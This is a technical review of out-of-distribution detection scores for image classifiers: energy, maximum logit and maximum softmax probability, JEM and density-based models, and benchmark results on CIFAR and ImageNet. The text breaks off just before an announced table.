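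In a one-dimensional example from the paper, two classes have means 2 and −2, both with variance 1. The distance-based logits are −½(x − 2)² and −½(x + 2)², and the linear logits are 2x − 2 and −2x − 2.

| x | True density | −E, distance-based logits | −E, linear logits | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | −1.307 | −1.307 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 0.9997 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | −8.000 | 10.000 | 1.0000 |

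At x = 6, far from both classes, the true density is about 3,000 times lower than at x = 2. The distance-based logits correctly give a lower score there. With the linear logits, the score rises from 2 to 10 and keeps rising as x moves further away. A detector that used this score would rate the inputs least like the training data as the most likely to be in-distribution, and the MSP would do no better.

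The mean logits explain the difference. For the linear logits, the mean is −2 at every x because the weights, 2 and −2, sum to zero. For the distance-based ones, it is −½(x² + 4), which falls from −4 at x = 2 to −20 at x = 6. The softmax part of the energy is identical in the two cases, so only the mean logit makes the score follow the density. Gradient descent with weight decay pushes a linear classifier on x towards weights that sum to zero, and so towards logits with the wrong energy.

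A deep network applies its linear layer to learned features rather than to x, so its energy need not fail in this way. But the example shows that the energy can rank inputs very badly even when the class probabilities are correct and the mean logit is constant.

### Assumptions about the inputs of each class

It might seem that a classifier's good performance supports the Gaussian assumption, since Gaussian classes lead to exactly the probabilities that the classifier has learned. But the assumption concerns p(x | y), the density of inputs within a class, while cross-entropy evaluates only p(y | x). Bayes' rule connects the two:

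p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y)

Computing p(x | y) by Bayes' rule requires p(y | x), p(y) and p(x). A perfectly trained classifier gives p(y | x), and counting labels gives p(y), but p(x) is the density that the energy was supposed to provide. Assuming a form for p(x | y) therefore adds an assumption about p(x) that does not come from the classifier.

In the one-dimensional example, the correct probability of the class with mean 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)). Suppose instead that x is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and that the labels follow the same formula. The inputs of each class are then spread almost evenly over one half of the range rather than in a bell curve, and x = 6 is as common as x = 2. The same logits minimize the expected cross-entropy in both cases, so we can't tell from a classifier reaching this minimum which kind of data it was trained on.

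For deep networks, Morteza and Li make the Gaussian assumption about the features in the layer before the logits. They cite earlier experiments and show a two-dimensional plot of CIFAR-10 features to support it. They then estimate the class means and the covariance from the training data and use them to calculate the missing shift, rather than relying on training to produce it. However, the result is a density over features, so two very different images with the same features get the same value.

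Burapacheep and Li's model of features on a sphere has a similar problem. Fixing the lengths of the features and class vectors greatly limits arbitrary logit shifts, but the labels still can't be used to check whether the features of each class have the assumed shape. Testing either assumption requires looking at the features themselves, for example by checking how well the fitted density predicts the features of held-out images.

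## How energy, maximum logit and maximum softmax probability are related

Liu and colleagues used the equation log MSP = E + f_max to argue against the MSP. Rearranging it shows how energy compares with the maximum logit, which their experiments did not include:

−E = f_max − log MSP

The MSP is at most 1. It is also at least 1/K, because K probabilities that add up to one can't all be smaller than that. So −log MSP lies between 0 and log K, and

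f_max ≤ −E ≤ f_max + log K

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this bound to explain why the two scores behave alike. The difference between the scores is largest when all the logits are equal, reaching 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with a thousand.

Let R be the sum of exp(f_k) over every class except the predicted one. Then

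exp(−E) = exp(f_max) + R

MSP / (1 − MSP) = exp(f_max) / R

Taking the exponential of a score, or turning a probability into odds, doesn't change how it ranks inputs. Negative energy therefore ranks inputs by exp(f_max) + R, the MSP by exp(f_max) / R, and the maximum logit by exp(f_max) alone, where R is the sum of the exponentials of the other logits.

The identity also limits how the scores can disagree. Since f_max = −E + log MSP, the maximum logit is the sum of the negative energy and the log MSP, and higher values of all three indicate a more familiar input. If one input has a higher negative energy and a higher MSP than another, it must also have a higher maximum logit. If two inputs have the same maximum logit, negative energy and the MSP rank them in opposite orders, or both tie. If two inputs have the same MSP, their negative energies differ by as much as their maximum logits. *Revisiting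 Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-class example of the last case. Both inputs have an MSP of 0.70, but their maximum logits are 0.56 and 0.98, so their negative energies are 0.92 and 1.34.

### Confident predictions

When the MSP is close to 1, −log MSP is close to 0, and energy is almost the same as the maximum logit. This applies to the CIFAR-10 image and the house number that Liu and colleagues used to motivate their score:

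| Image | MSP | Negative energy | Maximum logit (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 11.19 | 11.19 |
| House number | 0.99 | 7.11 | 7.10 |

Rounding in the MSPs hardly affects the maximum logits. Even if the 1.0 stood for 0.95, the first maximum logit would still be 11.14. The example is a reason to prefer energy to the MSP, but not to the maximum logit, which separates the two images just as well.

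More generally, suppose input A has a higher maximum logit than input B. Energy reverses that order only if

f_max(A) − f_max(B) < log MSP(A) − log MSP(B)

When two inputs both have an MSP of at least 0.99, energy and maximum logit can rank them in opposite orders only if their maximum logits differ by less than about 0.01. With K classes, such a reversal is impossible at any level of confidence if the maximum logits differ by more than log K.

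On CIFAR-10, where networks are usually confident, maximum logit and energy give nearly the same results. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report average AUROCs of 89.55% for maximum logit and 89.64% for energy over six OOD datasets. Liang, Hou and colleagues trained a different network on CIFAR-10 and found average FPR95s of 48.23% and 48.25%.

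The results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, are less uniform. Kim, Yoon and Jin calculated what share of the negative energy comes from the maximum logit. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the average share was 97.6% on familiar images and 92.3% on unfamiliar ones. For Swin-B, a transformer, the shares were 97.1% and 92.8%. Yet replacing the maximum logit with energy lowered the AUROC by 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and by 8 points on Swin-B. The rest of the negative energy, though small, can change many rankings if the maximum logits of familiar and unfamiliar images are close together, and the average share doesn't measure how close they are.

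The rest of the energy score, −log MSP, also tends to make OOD inputs harder to detect. They usually have a lower MSP, so this term raises their scores more than those of familiar inputs. Energy can still do better than the maximum logit if enough familiar inputs resemble several classes at once, because the term raises their scores too.

### Ambiguous predictions

The logits (5, 0, 0) and (5, 4.9, 0) have the same maximum, so energy and the MSP must rank them in opposite orders. The classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one class for the first input and splits it almost evenly between two classes for the second, yet the second input is more familiar by its energy score.

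| Logits | Maximum logit | MSP | Negative energy | Expected logit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.987 | 5.01 | 4.93 | 0.08 |
| (5, 4.9, 0) | 5 | 0.523 | 5.65 | 4.94 | 0.71 |

The last two columns come from another way of splitting the energy. The earlier split averaged log p_k = f_k + E over the classes with equal weights. Using the probabilities p_k as weights instead, and writing H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k for the entropy of the softmax distribution, gives

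−E = Σ_k p_k f_k + H(p)

The first term is the average of the logits, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. It is almost the same for the two inputs, so nearly all of the difference in energy comes from entropy. Greater uncertainty in the classifier's prediction therefore makes an input score as more familiar.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the input. If the second set of logits comes from a photograph of a dog that could be either of two breeds in the training data, a high score is appropriate. If it comes from a photograph of a wolf and the training data contains no wolves, the classifier's confusion has wrongly raised the score. The logits alone don't distinguish these cases.

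When m classes tie for the highest logit and the others have negligible probability, the MSP is 1/m and the negative energy is f_max + log m. A tie between five breeds therefore divides the MSP by five and raises the negative energy by log 5 ≈ 1.61.

### Two classes and more than two

With two classes and logits that sum to zero, none of this can happen. Call the larger logit a, so that the other is −a and a is at least 0. The three scores are

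- maximum logit: a
- MSP: 1 / (1 + exp(−2a))
- negative energy: log(exp(a) + exp(−a))

The first two increase with a. The derivative of the third is (exp(a) − exp(−a)) / (exp(a) + exp(−a)), which is positive for every a above 0, so it also increases. All three scores therefore rank inputs by a alone and have the same AUROC and FPR95. The same is true if the two logits have any other fixed sum, since that only adds a constant to both.

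If the sum of the logits varies between inputs, the scores can rank inputs differently even with two classes. The logits (2, 0) have an MSP of 0.88 and a negative energy of 2.13, while (5, 4) have an MSP of 0.73 and a negative energy of 5.31.

With three classes, the scores can disagree even when the sum of the logits is fixed. With two classes, fixing the sum leaves only the gap between the logits free to vary, and all three scores increase with that gap. With three, two numbers can vary, and the scores combine them differently. For example, (4, −2, −2) and (4, 3.5, −7.5) both sum to zero and have a maximum of 4, but the first has the higher MSP (0.995 versus 0.622) and the lower negative energy (4.00 versus 4.47). Standard training roughly favors a constant mean logit, but even a perfectly constant one would not make the three scores equivalent with three classes.

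Adding classes also gives R more weight, because it sums over more logits. In the next table, the maximum logit is always 5 and all the other logits are equal. Lowering them from 0 to −1 means that the classifier assigns lower probabilities to the other classes.

| Classes | Other logits | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.943 | 5.06 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.978 | 5.02 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.129 | 7.05 |
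| 1,000 | −1 | 0.288 | 6.25 |

The change lowers the negative energy by 0.04 with ten classes and by 0.80 with a thousand. With a thousand classes, it also more than doubles the MSP. In a network with a constant mean logit, the other logits could not all fall together like this, but their spread could still change.

When similar classes share the probability, the MSP gives familiar images a lower score, which led Hendrycks and colleagues to propose the maximum logit. Energy rises in that case, so it doesn't penalize those images, but it also raises the score of any OOD image that partly resembles many classes. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the maximum logit's advantage over the MSP can exceed 10% on individual OOD datasets when there are many classes, and they suggest that earlier work missed this because the experiments were small.

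### Temperature

At temperature T, the negative energy is T · log Σ_k exp(f_k / T), and the bound becomes

f_max ≤ −E ≤ f_max + T · log K

As T approaches 0, the upper limit falls to f_max, and the energy score turns into the maximum logit.

Multiplying every logit by a number above 1 has a similar effect, because it is equivalent to lowering the temperature and then rescaling the score. Some detectors do this before computing the energy. SCALE, for example, multiplies the features before the last layer by a factor calculated for each input. Kim, Yoon and Jin prove that, if the last layer has no biases and the maximum logit is positive, a larger factor never reduces the maximum logit's share of the negative energy, and the share approaches 100% as the factor grows. With their corrected version of this factor, the share on ResNet-50 rounded to 100.0% for familiar images and 99.9% for OOD images,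 so the energy score was in effect a scaled maximum logit.

For high temperatures, the calculation uses the inverse temperature β = 1/T. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the first derivative of log Σ_k exp(βf_k) with respect to β is the mean of the logits, weighted by the softmax probabilities at that temperature, and that the second derivative is their variance. At β = 0, all classes have the same probability, so these are the ordinary mean m and variance v of the K logits. Expanding around β = 0 and multiplying by T gives

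−E ≈ T · log K + m + v / (2T)

The first term is the same for every input. At a very high temperature, the energy score therefore ranks inputs by their mean logit, and the variance matters only if the means are almost equal.

The mean logit is a poor basis for detection if it is uninformative, and a worse one if it is higher for unfamiliar inputs. Liang, Hou and colleagues measured logits in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 images, the largest logit averaged 9.02 and the other nine averaged −0.12. On house numbers, the averages were 5.51 and 0.84. The mean over all ten logits is therefore 0.79 for the CIFAR-10 images and 1.31 for the house numbers. The mean was also higher for the unfamiliar images in their four other comparisons: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and textures on this network, and natural scenes on an ImageNet classifier.

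The table shows the effect of temperature by treating these averages as the logits of two single images, each with its nine smaller logits equal. It omits the common term T · log 10.

| Temperature | Familiar image | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 9.02 | 5.51 |
| 1 | 6.72 | 3.29 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.31 |

Somewhere between T = 5 and T = 10 the order flips, and the house number gets the higher score.

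This may explain why FPR95 rose between T = 1 and T = 1,000 in Liu and colleagues' results. They attribute the rise to more uniform predictions, but uniform predictions need not harm the ranking. If the mean logit were exactly constant, the variance would determine the ranking, and in this example the familiar image has the larger variance (7.5 against 2.0). But at T = 1,000 the larger variance gives it an advantage of only 0.003, so even tiny differences in the mean logit outweigh it. This explanation is a conjecture, because their network was not the one in the table.

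The experiment also didn't test temperatures below 1, so it doesn't show that T = 1 is the best choice. On any network where the maximum logit does better than energy at T = 1, energy at a low enough temperature would too.

A high temperature has the opposite effect on the MSP. Liang, Li and Srikant found that raising it improved detection on CIFAR-10, with little further gain above about T = 100. They show that the softmax score at high temperature depends on

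U_1 − U_2 / (2T)

where U_1 is the average gap between the largest logit and the others, and U_2 is the average squared gap. Familiar images tend to have a larger U_1, which helps detection. But among images with similar U_1, familiar ones tend to have a larger U_2, which hurts. Raising T shrinks the harmful term until only U_1 matters.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves U_1 unchanged, and high logits for the other classes reduce it. In the example, U_1 is correctly higher for the familiar image (9.14) than for the house number (4.67). Liang, Hou and colleagues propose U_1 as a score called LogitGap, then restrict it to the highest-ranked logits because the lowest ones add noise.

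### Which sign the other logits should have

Energy rises when the logit of a class other than the predicted one rises, the MSP falls, and the maximum logit stays the same. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, describe this as a choice of sign: plus for energy, minus for the MSP, and no contribution for the maximum logit. They compared the three scores on networks trained on ImageNet, and a different one had the lowest FPR95 on each of these three:

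| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.82% | 80.26% | 86.06% |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95% | 66.39% | 64.33% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.19% | 47.94% | 48.67% |

They conclude that a minus sign suits ResNet-50d, a plus sign suits MobileNetV3, and Swin does best with the maximum logit alone. The Swin result holds for FPR95 but not for AUROC, where the MSP is slightly better than the maximum logit (83.68% against 83.56%). For the other two networks, both measures give the same order.

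Comparing the three scores tests the sign only indirectly, because the scores also differ in how much weight they give each logit. Shijo and colleagues therefore tested the sign separately. They sorted each image's logits from largest to smallest and standardized the logit at each rank, using that rank's mean and standard deviation on the training data. They then either added the average of the other 999 standardized logits to the largest one or subtracted it. Subtracting worked better on ResNet-50d and adding worked better on MobileNetV3, as the first comparison had suggested.

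Using a single sign for all ranks was also too crude. In Eva, a large vision transformer, the 2nd and 350th largest logits had similar distributions on ImageNet images and on photographs of plants and animals outside ImageNet's classes. The 190th and 900th largest separated the two sets about as well as the maximum logit did. In ResNet-50d, the 350th largest also separated them well. Such low-ranked logits have little effect on energy, whatever their sign, because energy's sensitivity to each logit is proportional to that class's probability.

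Shijo and colleagues then chose a sign for each rank without real OOD data. They made artificial outliers by blending pairs of training images from different classes and by sampling unlikely feature vectors from a bell curve fitted to the training features. A rank gets a plus sign if its average logit is at least as high on training images as on the outliers, and a minus sign otherwise. Choosing signs this way worked better than either fixed sign for all six networks they tested. Their final detector also keeps only the most useful tenth of the ranks, and on average it outperformed all three simple scores.

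They don't explain why networks differ in this way, but the difference matters for the density claim. If log-sum-exp were the log density of the inputs, a higher logit for any class would be evidence of familiarity in every network, so the sign would always be plus. But on ResNet-50d, treating the other logits as evidence against familiarity works better. Either that network's energy does not follow the input density, or density is not what separates these OOD images from familiar ones.

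## Experiments on whether a truer density makes a better detector

If energy works because it approximates the log density of the training data, a model that fits this density better should also be a better detector. Researchers have tested this by adding a density objective to a classifier and by using models trained only to estimate density. The results mostly contradict the prediction.

### Adding a likelihood term to a classifier

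JEM, the joint energy-based model of Grathwohl and colleagues, adds log p(x) to the usual classification objective. The gradient of this likelihood term with respect to the network's weights is

∇ log p(x) = (average of ∇E(x′) over samples x′ from the model) − ∇E(x)

The average comes from differentiating log Z, so training never has to compute Z. Training lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of samples, and the two effects balance once the samples are distributed like the training images. A logit shift that gave the wrong inputs lower energy would upset this balance, so this term constrains the energy in a way that cross-entropy does not.

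The hard part is drawing the samples. JEM uses Langevin dynamics, which starts from some image and repeatedly applies

x ← x − (α/2) · ∂E/∂x + noise

Each step moves the image towards lower energy and adds a little Gaussian noise. If the noise variance equals the step-size parameter α, and α shrinks slowly enough, the images eventually follow the model's density. Grathwohl and colleagues could run only 20 steps per training update. They set α to 2 but used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The correct value, 1.41, would swamp an image whose pixels range from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this is no longer a valid sampler. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, treat it as an approximate search for low-energy images.

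JEM therefore has a density objective, but only a rough one. Nobody can directly check how well its density fits, because the likelihood of held-out images depends on the unknown Z. Grathwohl and colleagues note that it can be hard to verify that the model is learning at all.

### Why training is unstable

To save time, JEM stores 10,000 earlier samples and continues from them, restarting from random noise only 5% of the time. Occasionally a stored sample has much higher energy than the rest, higher even than fresh noise. Its gradient is then orders of magnitude larger than those of the other samples, and the model diverges.

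Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and ignoring atypical samples, but found no version that stabilized training without harming the model. Lowering the learning rate and taking more sampling steps helped but slowed training. Sometimes they restarted from a saved checkpoint with a different random seed. Starting every sample from scratch was more stable, but it took at least 80 sampling steps per update, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and those models still diverged late in training.

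Yang and Ji found that the official JEM code regularly diverged before epoch 60 of 150. To stabilize training, they limited how far each sampling step can move the image and started new samples from Gaussians fitted to each class's training images instead of from noise. With 20 sampling steps, their version did not diverge. With 10, it trained about 1.5 times as fast as JEM and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.9% to 93.5%. They also report improvements over JEM in most tests of OOD detection, calibration and robustness. Because the changes also improved the classifier, these results don't show how much of the gain came from a better density.

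### Detection with the likelihood term

For JEM, log p(x) is the negative energy minus a constant, so its likelihood score is equivalent to the energy score of a network trained to model the input density. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-100 images and celebrity faces (CelebA) as the OOD data. The last row comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained their own network, and the other rows come from Grathwohl and colleagues.

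| Model and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, likelihood | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, MSP | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Plain classifier, MSP | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Plain classifier, negative energy | 91% | 87% | 78% |

The same formula, log-sum-exp, gives 91% on house numbers when the network is trained without a density objective and 67% when it is trained with one. The comparison is loose because the networks also differ in other ways. JEM had a test error of 7.1%, against 5.2% for Liu and colleagues' network, and left out batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales features during training.

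The two JEM rows avoid this problem because both scores come from the same network. The MSP is the better score on all three datasets, even though Liu and colleagues' argument against it should apply best to JEM, whose energy has been fitted to the data. The MSP also does better on blends of CIFAR-10 images (75% against 65%) and on constant images (84% against 51%). Likelihood does better only on uniform random noise, where it separates the two sets perfectly and the MSP scores 41%, worse than guessing.

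JEM's likelihood score reached 67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50% for IGEBM, an earlier energy-based model whose score came from a version trained without labels. Grathwohl and colleagues suggest label information as one possible reason for the improvement.

A cleaner test would vary only the density objective. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained eleven JEMs with the same architecture and data, varying only a weight α between purely discriminative training (α = 0) and purely generative training (α = 1). They compared the models with human vision on six benchmarks, and the closest match was always at an intermediate α. Computing energy scores across such a series would show whether detection improves as the density objective gains weight. This would still take a lot of compute. For ImageNet, Chang Ortega and colleagues had to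 use compressed images from a pretrained autoencoder to keep training feasible.

### High density is not the same as being typical

Even an exact density can mislead in high dimensions, so fixing the inaccuracy of JEM's density would not necessarily make it a better detector. Suppose images of 3,072 numbers followed a standard bell curve in every coordinate. The density would be highest at the center, where every number is zero, but nearly all samples would lie about 55 units from the center, where the log density is about 1,536 lower. A detector based on the true density would therefore give its highest score to the all-zero image, which practically never occurs.

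Grathwohl and colleagues raise this problem and propose a different score, the negative norm of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image. They expect the density to change rapidly around points that have high density but are not typical. For JEM, this score raised the AUROC from 67% to 83% on house numbers, from 67% to 82% on CIFAR-100 and from 75% to 79% on faces.

The reasoning behind the gradient score is incomplete, however. In the bell-curve example, the gradient is zero at the center, so the new score also ranks the center as the most familiar point. The score improved detection with JEM, but not reliably with Glow, a model that computes density through a chain of invertible transformations. With Glow, it reached 95% on house numbers but only 46% on CIFAR-100 and 29% on faces.

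### Models trained only for density

Glow and PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, compute a normalized density exactly, so they avoid JEM's sampling problem. But Nalisnick and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that such models can assign higher densities to OOD images than to images like those they were trained on. When Grathwohl and colleagues used the density of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect house numbers, the AUROC was 5%, which means a house number had a higher density than a CIFAR-10 image in about 95% of pairs.

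Adding class labels to Glow raised this only to 7%. Liu and colleagues list the version with labels at 64% in their comparison with generative models, but that figure comes from its softmax score.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar result for PixelCNN++, which had an AUROC of 7% on house numbers. A variational autoencoder, another common generative model, reached 21%.

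These results weaken the case for interpreting energy as density. A plain classifier's negative energy ranks the CIFAR-10 image above the house number in 91% of pairs, while PixelCNN++ ranks the house number higher in 93%, so the two scores cannot both follow the density of CIFAR-10 images. If PixelCNN++ is roughly right, energy detects house numbers because it departs from the density. If PixelCNN++ is wrong, even training directly on density doesn't produce a reliable density for unfamiliar images, and there is even less reason to expect one from training with cross-entropy.

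The master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* compared energy-based models with other density estimators on tabular and image data. Although energy-based models have a more flexible form, the basic versions were not inherently better at detecting OOD inputs on most datasets.

### Density as a comparison with noise

Bitterwolf and colleagues offer an explanation of why density is a weak criterion for images. Consider a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that an input is a training image and not uniform random noise. If pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the noise has density 1 everywhere. Let λ be the ratio of noise inputs to training images. By Bayes' rule, an ideal discriminator gives

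probability of being a training image = p(x) / (p(x) + λ)

This probability increases with p(x) for any positive λ. With λ = 1, densities of 0.5, 3 and 9 give probabilities of 0.33, 0.75 and 0.90. Ranking inputs by true density therefore gives the same order, and so the same AUROC and FPR95, as ranking them with an ideal discriminator against uniform noise (their Lemma 3).

Telling photographs from noise is easy, and it seems to require learning little about what distinguishes one kind of photograph from another. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a real discriminator on CIFAR-10 and noise, its loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs. The AUROCs were:

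| OOD images | PixelCNN++ density | Discriminator against noise |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 7.1% | 71.2% |
| Classrooms | 89.0% | 34.7% |
| Faces | 57.8% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 47.3% |
| Smoothed noise | 77.9% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% |

PixelCNN++ and the discriminator both detect uniform noise perfectly but are unreliable on everything else. Over seven OOD sets, excluding uniform noise, PixelCNN++ averages 57.1% and the discriminator 45.9%. JEM's likelihood also gave a perfect result on noise and modest ones on photographs.

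The lemma doesn't explain why PixelCNN++ fails on house numbers, because it describes ideal models, and the trained ones give very different results. It also doesn't prove that the true density would fail. If house numbers almost never occur among CIFAR-10 images, their true density should be tiny, and an ideal discriminator against noise would also rank them low. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that in practice, comparing images with noise does little to control the scores a model learns to give unfamiliar photographs, because noise almost never looks like a photograph.

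### Density depends on the coordinates

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh make an objection that applies even to a perfect density model, in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021). A density is an amount of probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume. If an invertible function g turns the input x into u = g(x), without losing any information, the density becomes

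p(u) = p(x) / |det ∂g/∂x|

The denominator is the factor by which g stretches the space around x. It can differ between inputs, so dividing by it can change their ranking.

Suppose an input is a single brightness value x between 0 and 1, with density 2x. One could record the same measurement as x, x² or x³:

| Brightness x | Density in terms of x | Density in terms of x² | Density in terms of x³ |
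|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

When brightness is measured as x, the brighter input has the higher density. With x², the two densities are equal, and with x³ the order reverses. The inputs and their probabilities are the same in all three cases. The choice of scale also matters in practice because image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale.

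An input with zero density still has zero density after any such change, because zero divided by a positive number is zero. The objection is therefore strongest when unfamiliar inputs are rare but possible. It also shows that Lemma 3 depends on an unstated choice of variable, because noise that is uniform in x is not uniform in x².

The ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the stretching factor cancels. But a ratio requires a second distribution, and choosing one amounts to deciding what unfamiliar inputs look like. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that such a ratio ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal discriminator between the two distributions. They later extend this kind of analysis to energy fine-tuned on outliers.

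The second distribution is hard to choose. Ren and colleagues (2019) used training images with some pixels randomly changed and reported an AUROC of 93.1% on house numbers. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran Ren's code with 10% of the pixels changed and got 12.6%. The ratio's average AUROC over the same seven OOD sets as before was 59.7%, barely better than that of the plain PixelCNN++ density.

### A density over learned features

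If the coordinates matter, a density over a classifier's features may work better than one over pixels. Burapacheep and Li argue that labels steer the features towards the content of an image and away from its background. Their log-sum-exp score for features on a sphere is

S(z) = τ · log Σ_k exp(μ_k · z / τ)

where z is the unit-length feature vector, μ_k is the direction of class k and τ is a temperature. The bell curve that they assume for each class, a von Mises–Fisher distribution, is centered on μ_k and has a width set by τ.

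They tested the score on ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. The far OOD sets were photographs of plants and animals, textures, and general web images. The near OOD set was NINCO, whose images closely resemble those in ImageNet's classes. The table gives FPR95, so lower is better.

| Method | Training | Far OOD | Near OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Cross-entropy on ordinary features | 38.39% | 60.58% |
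| ASH | Cross-entropy on ordinary features | 19.52% | 52.99% |
| CIDER | Features on a sphere | 24.24% | 57.42% |
| Burapacheep and Li's score | Features on a sphere | 15.27% | 48.15% |

Burapacheep and Li's score improves on energy by a large margin, but their comparison changed the network's training as well as the score. The energy baseline used a standard pretrained network, while their score used one pretrained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, and then fine-tuned for another 100 epochs.

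CIDER is a partial control because it trains with a similar loss on the sphere but scores an image by its distance to the nearest training features. It achieves 14 of the 23 points of improvement on far OOD images without using a log density. The other 9 points may come from the new score, although CIDER's training also differs somewhat. ASH, which alters the features of an ordinary network before scoring, achieves 19 of the 23 points without any density interpretation. A fairer test would compare log-sum-exp, the maximum logit and the MSP on one network with features on a sphere.

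The density is also partly an assumption, since training on labels doesn't test whether the features follow the assumed bell curves. The theorem ties the score to the trained model's density only if the temperature τ is the same in training and testing. Burapacheep and Li report τ = 0.1 in training and 0.05 in testing, so their test score corresponds to narrower classes than the ones used in training. They chose the test value by how well it separated clean images from copies with added speckle noise, not by how well the density fitted held-out features.

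On CIFAR-100, the new score beat energy only on far OOD images, where it lowered the average FPR95 from 59.12% to 44.51%. On near OOD images, it raised the average from 59.31% to 61.83%, and plain MSP did slightly better than both, at 58.84%.

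## Benchmark comparisons on trained image classifiers

A plain classifier's energy can be a useful score even if it isn't a log density. To measure how useful, researchers compute several scores from the same logits of a frozen classifier, one they don't train further. Any difference in detection then comes from the score, not the network.

### CIFAR classifiers

Liu and colleagues used six OOD sets to test a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing the MSP with the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, but the average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%.

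| OOD images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
| Places (Places365) | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN) | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN) | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |

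Energy has the lower FPR95 on all six sets. It also has the lower AUROC on textures and house numbers, so which score is better on those two sets depends on the measure.

FPR95 and AUROC can rank the MSP and energy scores differently because FPR95 uses one threshold and AUROC averages over all of them. The average share of OOD images accepted is 100% minus the AUROC. For textures, this is 11.5% with the MSP and 14.8% with energy. Energy accepts fewer textures at the 95% threshold, so it must accept more at some other thresholds.

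Suppose there are twenty familiar images and ten OOD images. Score A ranks eighteen familiar images above all the OOD images, and each of the other two above only four of them. A threshold that accepts nineteen familiar images (95%) must accept one of those two, and therefore six OOD images as well, so FPR95 is 60%. AUROC is 94%. Score B ranks seven OOD images below every familiar image, and each of the other three above ten familiar images. Its FPR95 is only 30%, but its AUROC is also lower, at 85%.

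Something similar may have happened with the textures. The MSP gives low scores to familiar images that resemble two classes, and these images pull down the 95% threshold. Energy doesn't penalize them, but it may give some textures very high scores. This is a conjecture, since the published averages don't show which images moved relative to the threshold.

The comparison also depends on the choice of OOD sets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues maintain a standard set of benchmarks, described in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), that excludes the resized LSUN scenes because obvious artefacts make them too easy to detect, but includes textures, house numbers and places. On these three sets alone, energy has a lower average AUROC than the MSP in Liu and colleagues' results (88.69% against 89.53%) but a much better average FPR95 (42.84% against 55.75%).

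With CIFAR-100 as the training data, energy scores lowered the average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60% and raised the average AUROC from 75.53% to 79.56%. Most of the improvement in FPR95 came from the cropped scenes, where it fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. Over the other five sets, it fell by only 1.9 points on average. On house numbers, FPR95 worsened from 84.59% to 85.82% while AUROC improved from 71.44% to 73.99%, the reverse of the earlier mixed result.

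The energy score outperformed the MSP most consistently on a house-number classifier. It had a lower FPR95 and a higher AUROC on all six OOD sets, with the average FPR95 falling from 22.52% to 13.83% and the average AUROC rising from 96.33% to 97.18%.

### Near and far OOD images

On ImageNet, the result depends on the OOD images used. Burapacheep and Li report scores for a standard ResNet-50. On three far OOD sets, energy averaged an AUROC of 89.92% and an FPR95 of 38.39%, compared with 85.25% and 51.45% for the MSP. On the near OOD set NINCO, the MSP was slightly ahead in AUROC (79.95% against 79.70%) and further ahead in FPR95 (56.87% against 60.58%). Energy's biggest AUROC gain over the MSP was on textures, from 80.13% to 88.26%, although textures were its worst set on CIFAR-10.

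Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern across four benchmarks. They trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), and used a pretrained ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs. The "MSP, fitted T" column shows results for the MSP after temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence.

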